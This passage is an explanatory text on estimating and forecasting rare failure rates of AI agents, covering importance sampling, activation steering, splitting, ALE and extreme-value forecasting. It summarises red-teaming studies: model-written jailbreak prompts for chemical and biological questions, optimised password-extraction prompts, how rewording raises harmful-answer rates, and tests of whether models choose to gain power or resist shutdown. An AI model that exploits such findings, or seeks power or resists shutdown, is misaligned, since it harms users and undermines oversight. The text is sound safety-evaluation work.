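One objection is that the result depends on t, and an operator who wants to release a system has an incentive to choose a high value. In the airline's example, raising t from 10% to 90% cuts the required test by a factor of seven, and raising it to 95% eliminates the test.

Zhao and colleagues propose basing t on what share of the earlier systems that passed similar checks proved as reliable as intended after long use. They also suggest giving more weight to simple safety mechanisms that don't rely on machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify these by established methods. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues try to extend this to neural networks by collecting evidence from each stage of development, including mathematical checks that small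 changes to an input don't change the output. Their framework assumes that the network and its usage distribution stay fixed, and they list justifying or relaxing such assumptions as an open problem.

Most AI systems have little history to draw on. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even in conventional software, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. An airline could keep such a record for its own agent. If it has released nine versions, and each was later found to fail less than once in 100,000 sessions, the formula for a development process gives a t of 10/11, or 91%. With one previous release, t would be 67%. The calculation is valid only if the tenth version resembles the others, and a switch to a new language model could make the record almost irrelevant.

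The airline can show how the result depends on t by reporting the factor of 14.9 separately. A regulator can then apply the factor to its own starting belief and find that t must be at least 56% for the result to reach 95%. This lets the two sides argue about the evidence for a specific number, though it doesn't settle what t should be.

Even a generous t does not make the rarest failures testable. Suppose the airline is 90% confident that its agent is ten times better than the limit for wrongful deletions, which is one in ten million. It still needs about 8.3 million clean sessions, or ten months of its real traffic, to be 95% confident that the agent meets the limit. To finish sooner, it would have to learn more from each session.

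## Estimating failure rates too low to count

The airline can learn more from each test by running failure-prone sessions more often than they occur in real use, then correcting the estimate for the difference. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It can estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 from a few thousand tests, but only if the evaluators know roughly which kinds of session are likely to fail.

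### Testing failure-prone sessions more often

Suppose 0.1% of the airline's sessions concern tickets bought partly with vouchers, and the agent pays a wrong refund in 1% of these sessions and never in any others. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. In a test of 2,000 ordinary sessions, the airline could expect about two voucher sessions and 0.02 failures, so it would almost certainly find none.

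Instead, the airline draws 1,000 of its 2,000 test sessions from the voucher sessions and the other 1,000 from the rest. It can now expect about ten failures. Dividing ten by 2,000 would give a far too high rate, because voucher sessions make up half of the test but only 0.1% of real use. The airline corrects for this by weighting each session:

weight = share in real use / share in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed sessions / number of test sessions

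A voucher session has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Ten failures therefore give an estimated rate of 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct.

In general, let P(x) be the probability of session x in real use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) equal 1 if the session fails and 0 if it doesn't. For n test sessions:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

A session that is 500 times as common in the test as in real use counts 1/500 as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

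A count of ten typically varies by about three by chance, so the estimate has a standard error of about 30%. Ordinary testing would need about a million sessions, 500 times as many, to be as precise. The airline also has to know how common voucher sessions are. If their true share is 0.2%, the estimate is half of what it should be.

### The slice that nobody sampled

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the test can include every kind of session that can fail. Suppose the agent also mishandles group bookings, which make up 0.05% of sessions and fail 10% of the time. These failures raise the true rate from one to six in 100,000 sessions. If the airline draws its other 1,000 test sessions only from individual bookings, its estimate will still be about one in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. The calculated standard error will still be about 30%, so the estimate will look fairly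 precise even though it is wrong.

Including group bookings at their ordinary frequency barely helps. The other 1,000 sessions would contain an average of 0.5 group bookings and 0.05 group-booking failures. In 95% of such tests, no group booking fails and the estimate is again about one in 100,000. In nearly all the rest, one failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, 17 times the true rate. The estimates would average to the true rate over many tests, but the airline runs only one test.

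The 1,000 ordinary sessions produced no failures, but by the rule of three, the failure rate outside the voucher sessions could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 times the estimate. If the airline had used all 2,000 tests on ordinary sessions and found no failures, this bound would have been 0.15%. Importance sampling measures a known weakness much more precisely, but it leaves fewer tests for bounding the rate of failures from unknown ones.

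Evaluators can't detect this problem by inspecting the weights. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the weights of the observed failures as a rough check on an estimate's stability, but they warn that well-behaved weights don't guarantee that the test covered failures it never produced.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few customers send the input that causes it, or because the agent seldom goes wrong on any given input. The probability that one fixed query produces a specified behaviour, when the model's answer is sampled, is the query's *elicitation probability*. The overall failure rate combines the two:

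failure rate = sum over all inputs of (share of real use × elicitation probability)

A failure rate of one in 100,000 could mean that one session in 100,000 contains a request the agent always mishandles. Evaluators would have to find that request, but a single run would expose the failure. The same rate could mean that the agent mishandles every request once in 100,000 attempts, in which case evaluators could use any request but would have to run it a great many times.

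Harmful answers that a model gives only rarely to a particular request are easy to overlook. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

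The estimate also depends on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore not predict how often the model will fail in use. Extrapolating from tested queries to the much larger number in use is a separate problem.

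### Learning which inputs fail

In the voucher example, the airline already knew which sessions to sample. Kim and colleagues instead learn this from the tests themselves, using the *cross-entropy method*. They wrote school mathematics problems as templates in which names and numbers can vary, with about 100,000 versions of each. The search has four steps:

1. Draw versions at random, with every value equally likely.
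2. Run the model and keep the versions it gets wrong.
3. Make the values that appear in those failures more likely in the next round.
4. After ten rounds, mix the learned distribution with the original one and use importance weights to estimate the failure rate.

The mixing in the last step ensures that every version can still be drawn and limits the weights. If 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten.

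The search works best when many failures have the same cause. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the water term in a ratio was 1. In those cases, the model unnecessarily converted a cup of water into 16 teaspoons. In another problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most gains were far smaller. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the largest number of answers per vote and 10% mixing, the median gain was 4.6 times, and one had no gain.

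The 156-fold gain also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers. With eight answers per vote, the same model and template gained only 2.75-fold. Voting removes random errors and leaves those the model makes consistently, which are easier to trace to particular inputs. An airline's agent usually gets one attempt per customer, so its failures may be spread across more inputs.

The airline could still try the method without access to the model's inner workings, by varying language, currency, payment method and type of request. But the method adjusts its sampling using only the failures it has already found. If the failure rate is one in 100,000 and each round has 1,000 sessions, there is a 99% chance that the first round finds no failures and the sampling doesn't change. The airline would do better to start with cases that its hazard analysis and adversarial tests suggest might fail.

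### Making the model fail more often

Evaluators can study rare outputs by keeping the input fixed and changing the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Angell's team averages the activations for harmful examples, subtracts the average for harmless ones, and adds the result to the model's activations while it writes. This *activation steering* makes harmful answers much more common.

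The evaluators then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing that exact answer, divided by the steered model's. Suppose 200 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated failure rate is 200 × (1/4,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Getting 200 harmful answers from the original model would take about two million attempts.

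In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by a consistent 5% on each token, the product reaches about 17,000 after 200 tokens. A model that is steered too hard can also produce harmful answers that the original model would almost never write, and miss the ones it would. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered model with the original, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

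The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates came from 10,000 answers per request, so they couldn't confirm rates much below one in 10,000. The main comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, the cases where the method would be most useful. Some reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and nobody has checked whether they are even roughly right.

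Yang and colleagues train a changed copy of the model in which failures are common. To check their method on much rarer events, they chose very simple ones, such as whether a particular token appears in a short output. They could then estimate the reference rate by adding up the probability that the model gave the token at each step, so even runs in which the token never appeared contributed to the estimate.

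On 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, for events with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of trials, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples, but the method still used about 1/950 as much computing time overall. Direct sampling was more efficient for common events. For a three-word sequence that appeared about once in 400 outputs, training the copy brought the method's computing time to roughly 60 times that of direct sampling.

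Training the copy also requires a measure of how close it is to the failure. If the failure is a single token, the measure is that token's probability. If the failure is wrongly deleting an account, the airline might train the copy to issue more deletion commands, but it would then have to ensure that the copy still reached wrongful deletions by all the important routes.

### Reversing a fine-tune

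If developers made a failure rare by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further for a specific purpose), they already have a more failure-prone version to compare it with. Pernice and Aranguri used such a comparison in a method called logit-path extrapolation. They blended Qwen 3 4B with a version that lacked its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and measured how often different blends complied. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend got closer to the original model, so they extended that line to estimate a rate too low to observe without a great many samples.

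The researchers tested whether the method could separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. This took up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, but it is an easier task than measuring a rate, because a method can rank requests correctly while getting all their rates wrong by a factor of ten. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and the researchers warn that it may not hold in other settings.

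*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published in October 2026, extends this approach. In its main example, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through the time it takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. ALE estimates how often this happens in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** Compare the token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then push them in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures become common.
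2. **Locate.** Find a suitable level of amplification from how far the outputs have moved away from the original model's. This requires many samples, but nobody has to label them.
3. **Estimate.** Label about 1,000 outputs at that level, and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model.

The last step needs both a failure rate and a slope. The rate comes from counting failures. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the failed outputs, which show how much more likely each would become with slightly more amplification. The estimate is then:

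target rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a level 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. With a slope of, say, 1.7 per step, the estimated rate would be 0.121 × e^(−9.35), or about one in 100,000. If the slope were 10% lower, the estimate would be 2.5 times as high. Over a long extrapolation, even a small error in the slope can therefore change the estimated rate substantially.

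The researchers compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. One of the worst misses was for the rarest target among the longer programs, where the true rate was eight in 100,000 and ALE's estimate was about eight times too low.

ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same labelled outputs, but this estimate can be far too low if the amplified model doesn't produce some kinds of failure. In one programming task, the amplified model wrote none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model had produced in direct tests. Reweighting the failures it did write gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the amplified model wrote nearly all the relevant programs, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation. However, evaluators can't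 tell whether the amplified model has missed relevant programs without the direct test they wanted to avoid.

ALE mainly reduces the number of outputs that need labels. For the short expressions, it needed 14,300 labelled outputs, compared with 56,100 for a rival importance-sampling method. Including unlabelled outputs, though, it generated 50,200, only about a tenth fewer than the rival method. ALE therefore saves much more work when people have to review each output than when a program can label them. It also works only if the fine-tune changed how often the failure occurs, so it could not help the airline with a failure caused by a faulty refund tool.

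### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Evaluators can also break a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose the agent can delete the wrong account only if it first confuses two customers, then requests the deletion, and then skips the final confirmation:

P(wrong deletion) = P(confusion) × P(request, given confusion) × P(skipped check, given both)

If each probability is one in 100, the failure rate is one in a million. The airline starts 1,000 sessions, and about ten reach the first stage. It makes 100 copies of each of those ten and continues the 1,000 copies, and about ten reach the second stage. It copies those in the same way, and about ten of the final 1,000 end in a wrongful deletion. In this method, called *splitting*, the airline multiplies the three observed proportions and gets an estimate of about one in a million from 3,000 partial sessions.

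The airline must be able to copy a half-finished session, including the state of its simulated tools, and the copies have to differ in what they do next. The final sessions may also descend from only a few initial ones, so they contain less information than the same number of independent sessions. The formula also misses failures that happen in other ways. If a malicious document can make the agent delete an account without the agent confusing two customers, the estimate leaves out those deletions.

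*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that in principle avoids the last problem, because it doesn't require fixed stages. The method pauses a model partway through many answers and sorts the partial answers into groups. It makes more copies in groups that are rare but seem likely to lead to a failure, and drops some answers from crowded groups. Each partial answer carries a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that copying and dropping don't change any group's total. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that failed.

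The estimate is correct on average however the researchers form the groups, but bad groups make it very imprecise. The researchers estimated how often one prompt led a small model that writes children's stories to produce a toxic one. Direct sampling gave a rate of about one in 81,000, based on 13 toxic stories in about a million. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling with its best grouping, but less than half as efficient when partial stories were grouped only by how toxic they already were, apparently because it is hard to tell from an early fragment how a story will end. Even with the best grouping, individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself, so a single run could be badly wrong.

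Evaluators can reuse this method's results if they change their definition of failure, because every answer comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run, the true rate rose from 44 to 289 per million. From the old samples, their method gave an average estimate of 285 with a good grouping, while activation steering gave 121. Steering could similarly underestimate an airline's failure rate if the airline later decided to count wrong refunds that were promised as well as those that were paid, because a model steered towards paying wrong refunds may seldom promise one without paying it.

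Dorman and colleagues also work with whole answers, but repeatedly cut an answer at a random point and rewrite the rest. They accept or reject each rewrite, favouring answers with the property they are looking for, then correct for that preference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

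### Judging an estimate

Ordinary measures of error can favour estimates that are dangerously low. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1 million. One method estimates 1 in 100,000 and another estimates 1 in 10 million, so both are wrong by a factor of ten. If evaluators use squared relative error, the high estimate has an error of 81 and the low one has an error of 0.81. A method that always returned zero would have an error of 1, far better than the high estimate.

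Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the true rate treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equally large errors. Yang and colleagues report the 95th percentile of this error over repeated trials. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that often finds no failures can't get a good score by luck.

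Operators may also want to penalise low estimates more than high ones, because a low estimate can lead them to release an unsafe system. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that allows this. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is:

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. If ε is negligible, tenfold errors in either direction count equally when α is 1.5, but when α is 2, a tenfold underestimate counts almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

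The penalty for low estimates affected which method looked best. The researchers estimated how often random inputs would make very small models choose a particular next token, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their own method, which applies splitting to the model's activations, was usually the most accurate when high and low errors counted equally, but it sometimes gave estimates that were much too low. An older method tended to overestimate, and it did best when low estimates were penalized more heavily. Methods that searched directly for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero.

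The airline could reasonably prefer the method that overestimates when the failure is a wrongful deletion, but the same bias might needlessly delay a release when the failure is a harmless formatting error. Whoever chooses the method should therefore set the penalty first, for the same reason they set the target before the test.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in how far anyone has checked them:

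| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Lowest rate checked | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, for rare inputs | Ability to run the system | Finding the first failures | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failure-prone inputs it never tried |
| Activation steering | Model's weights | Examples of the failure and a search for good settings | About 1 in 10,000 | Steered model fails in different ways from the original |
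| Training a changed copy | Model's weights | Training for each failure | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens | Copy favours a few routes to the failure |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities from two models | Labelling at several levels | 1 in 100,000, for sorting requests only | Line bends between the measurements and the target |
| ALE | Token probabilities from two models | Many unlabelled samples | A few in 100,000 | Small error in the slope becomes a large one in the rate |
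| Weighted ensemble | Ability to pause and copy answers; activations help | Scoring partial answers | About 1 in 81,000 | Bad grouping makes single runs unreliable |
| Splitting on activations, for rare inputs | Model's weights | Fitting a model of typical activations | About 1 in a billion, for the next token | Fitted model is wrong about extreme cases |

The lowest rates in the table are for the most narrowly specified failures. Researchers have checked rates near one in a billion only for whether a particular token appears, and only in small models. For harmful answers or insecure code, the checks stop between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and none of these tests involved an agent using tools over a long session. The tests are limited mostly because counting such rare failures directly takes so many samples.

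An airline that uses a model through an API can use importance sampling on its inputs and perhaps split its sessions. It usually can't steer the model or see all the token probabilities, so it would have to ask the developer to run the other methods.

Before relying on any of these methods, the airline could test it on a failure common enough to count. If wrong refunds occur about once in 1,000 sessions, 100,000 ordinary sessions would give a direct estimate to within about 10%. A method that misses that rate by a factor of five is unlikely to do better on wrongful deletions. Passing the test would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the method works at one in ten million. The airline could also apply two methods with different assumptions to the same failure and investigate if they disagree. In the programming task where reweighting failed, ALE's two estimates differed by a factor of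 100.

As with forecasts from replayed traffic, a high estimate is a reason to act unless it depends on one or two heavily weighted sessions. But a low estimate does not justify relaxing a safeguard, because the test may have missed cases like the group bookings.

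## Forecasting the worst cases at the scale of deployment

Suppose the airline measures how often its agent fails on each of 1,000 test requests. The next 100,000 customers will probably send some requests on which the agent fails more often than on any of these. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting how often the agent will fail on the worst of them. It uses *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

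### Extrapolating from the worst test requests

The method starts with the elicitation probability of each test request, which the airline could estimate by running its agent on the same request many times. Suppose that among 1,000 randomly chosen refund requests, the tenth-highest probability of a wrong refund is 0.011 and the highest is 0.036. Then about one request in 100 has a probability of at least 0.011, and about one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.036. An ordinary test that ran each request once would have about an 83% chance of showing no wrong refund among the ten riskiest requests.

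To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. On this scale, the upper end of the distribution is often close to a straight line:

log(share of requests above the score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that one request in n exceeds:

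score at the 1-in-n level = −(log n + b) / a

To keep the arithmetic short, the airline can draw the line through two of its points. Their scores are −1.506 and −1.201, which gives a = −7.55 and b = −15.98. For n = 100,000, the score is −(11.51 − 15.98) / (−7.55), or −0.59, which converts back to a probability of about 0.16.

The line has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 0.737:

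| Level | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.51 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.45 | 0.086 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.81 | 0.16 |

The forecast is sensitive to chance variation in the test results. If the highest probability had been 0.05 instead of 0.036, the forecast would be 0.27, and if it had been 0.025, the forecast would be 0.08. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

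The theory also doesn't guarantee a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three standard distributions, and only one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how smoothly language models improve with more training. Experiments are needed to test whether it fits a particular model and failure.

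### Three measures of risk

The fitted line can answer three different questions about a deployment:

| Measure | Definition | In the airline's example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n requests | 16% for 100,000 requests |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | About 1 in 16,000 for a threshold of 10% |
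| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure if the agent answers each of the n requests once | Over 99.99% for 100,000 requests |

Worst-query risk matters most when someone can repeat a request. A fraudster who found the airline's worst request would have an 83% chance of getting a wrong refund within ten attempts. The airline can use behaviour frequency to decide whether there are enough unreliable requests to justify sending them to staff.

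Aggregate risk extends the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure by giving each request its own probability:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all requests, can be high even if no single request is risky. If each of 100,000 requests had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the worst-query risk would be only 0.01%, but at least one failure would be almost certain. To calculate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues use the measured probabilities for ordinary requests and the fitted line only for requests too rare to appear in the test.

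### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to get another model to answer it. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Because they had measured every prompt, they could check each forecast.

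Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The researchers also tried a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies on typical prompts to predict extreme ones. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous kind of error, and the baseline did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

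The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of over 2,000 on average. Many of these errors probably had no practical importance, because some of the probabilities were so small that confusing 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻³⁴ would not change any decision. Measured as a difference between probabilities, the average error was below two percentage points. A larger test reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

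The line had a larger advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency, where its forecasts were off by an average factor of about six and the baseline's by over 4,000. For aggregate risk, using tests of 1,000 prompts, the line's forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 and the baseline's by about 330.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would write one exact sentence containing the dangerous information. The researchers could calculate this without sampling any answers, but a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted every answer that contained a key term. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with about three for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be as risky as the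 worst in the test.

The researchers also tested less hostile inputs. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. A model's choices between two written options may also poorly predict what it does as an agent with real tools.

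The airline would need the more compute-intensive version of the method, because its agent can give a wrong refund through many different sequences of words and actions. Running 1,000 requests 1,000 times each takes a million runs. The airline could avoid most of these runs by running every request 100 times and continuing only with those that might be among the ten worst.

### Why forecasts are usually too high but sometimes far too low

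Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of such a forecast into parts:

forecast score − actual highest score ≈ rank error + curvature error − missing-type error

Rank error arises because a test score's rank only approximates how rare the score is. In a test of 1,000 requests, the method treats the highest score as the 1-in-1,000 level and the tenth-highest as the 1-in-100 level. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true levels are about 1 in 1,800 for the highest score and 1 in 105 for the tenth-highest. The method therefore makes scores appear to rise faster with rarity than they do, so its forecast tends to be too high.

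This error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If the true tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the forecast is, on average, about right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. If the deployment is a million times as large as the test, that factor is about 86. Rank error is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, where about two-thirds of the forecasts were too high and the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a different rule for assigning levels to the scores can remove the average error, but the random scatter would remain.

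Curvature error occurs when the tail bends away from the straight line used for the forecast. The forecast is too high if the risk levels off among the rarest requests, and too low if the risk rises faster than the line.

Missing-type error can be much larger than either. Suppose one request in 2,000 concerns a ticket shared between two airlines, and the agent mishandles 80% of these. A test of 1,000 requests has a 61% chance of containing none, while 100,000 requests would contain about 50. If the test contains none, the forecast of 0.16 would be five times too low. Drawing the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the test gives no information about shared tickets. The usual tendency to overestimate is therefore an unreliable safety margin.

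### Tests on real users' prompts and newer models

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their 11 Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the model's worst size. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast, so an operator that switches models should check the method again on the new one.

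Those factors exaggerate the usual error because each comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was worst. The tests also used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest set used by Jones and colleagues. Still, all 11 models showed errors in the dangerous direction, although rank error alone would shift forecasts in the opposite direction.

By contrast, WildChat forecasts of the longest reply and the highest toxicity rating were too high on average with a test of 5,000 prompts and a deployment of 50,000. For the offensive-word score on Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast was too low with a test of 1,000 prompts and too high with one of 25,000, though the deployment was ten times as large as the test in both cases. The airline could not correct for errors like these by multiplying every forecast by the same safety factor.

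Angell and colleagues replaced the single-sentence measure with their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used 30% of them as a test set, and accurately forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%. This is encouraging evidence that better estimates of elicitation probability are useful for forecasting. But the 70% standing in for deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split would have put rewordings of almost every request in both sets. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

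None of these studies checked a forecast at the scale of a major chatbot. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. They point out that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a larger deployment can also include many more kinds of request that the test lacked.

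### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly bad. In one trial without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk. Changes made for one input can still affect others, so the researchers also measure the risk afterwards.

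Their first main experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B. The model's instructions contained a secret password and an order never to reveal it, and user prompts tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that the researchers had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually had none of these, but a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not seen in training, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. Squared error on a logarithmic scale improved about 60-fold on average, compared with less than sixfold for training that simply reduced the risk. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

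In the second experiment, a small agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, while ordinary training to perform better reduced it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only when the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for ordinary training. In this experiment, making the agent better at its task gave most of the benefit.

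The results on real prompts are weaker. In the first attempts with toxic WildChat prompts, training destroyed the models' ability to answer, and most replies in a sample were strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training, which limited how far the model could change, improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The trained models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

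Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score measured only the first word of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none. An airline that trained its agent this way would need a similar check for failures that the training score didn't measure. It would also need examples of the rare requests, because the researchers tested their trained models only on kinds of input included in the training.

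### When the forecast is unreliable

The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. In one version of the password game, the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts came from the other kinds, and the typical error of the original model's forecast rose from a factor of about 57 to about 5,000. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. The airline therefore can't rely on a forecast just because its customers' average requests have barely changed.

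If the airline can put an upper limit on how much usage will change, it can adjust the forecast. For example, if it expects requests at every high level of risk to become at most five times as common, it can forecast for 500,000 requests instead of 100,000, which raises the worst-query risk from 0.16 to 0.23. The result is still an estimate, not an upper confidence bound.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more thoroughly. The prompts in the Anthropic study came from a fixed process that did not adapt to which prompts worked. An attacker who finds a request that works 16% of the time can repeat it, improve it and post it online. The request may then appear thousands of times a day instead of once in 100,000 prompts. Since rewording alone can greatly raise an elicitation probability, an attacker who tries many wordings may soon exceed the forecast. Adversarial testing is a better guide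 to what deliberate misuse could achieve.

A tail of the wrong shape is easier to detect, at least in part. The airline can fit the line to a random tenth of its test requests and compare the forecast with the highest scores among the rest. Repeating this with many random splits shows whether the line usually misses in one direction. The check covers only about a tenfold extrapolation and can't reveal a bend further out. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which fits similar slopes to the severity of language models' errors, warns that these slopes summarise the shape of the distribution but are not calibrated for extrapolation.

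The airline should also decide in advance how many of the highest scores to use. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that small samples, scores with a fixed maximum, and a cutoff chosen after seeing the data could each produce a convincing but false result about the tail. After correcting for these problems, the study found that tail shape distinguished four models no better than simpler statistics did. If the airline's forecast changes greatly when it uses 20 scores instead of 10, it should report both forecasts and collect more data before relying on either.

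## Deciding on release and rollout

When the airline finishes testing its agent, it has an upper bound on wrong refunds, a forecast from replayed conversations, a list of weaknesses that adversarial testers found, and perhaps a rough estimate for wrongful deletions. These results have different margins of error, and some may support release while others count against it. The airline still has to make one decision from them, but it can choose a partial release, limiting which customers the agent serves, which tasks it does, and how many sessions it handles.

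### How Waymo combines twelve criteria

Averaging the results into one score could let fast replies make up for wrongful deletions. But if a system must pass a strict test on every measure, good systems will often fail. A safe system with a 5% chance of failing each of twelve independent tests by bad luck has a 46% chance of failing at least one.

Waymo relies on judgment informed by separate targets. Favarò and colleagues, who work at the company, describe the twelve criteria that it reviews before approving a release. The table groups them by purpose:

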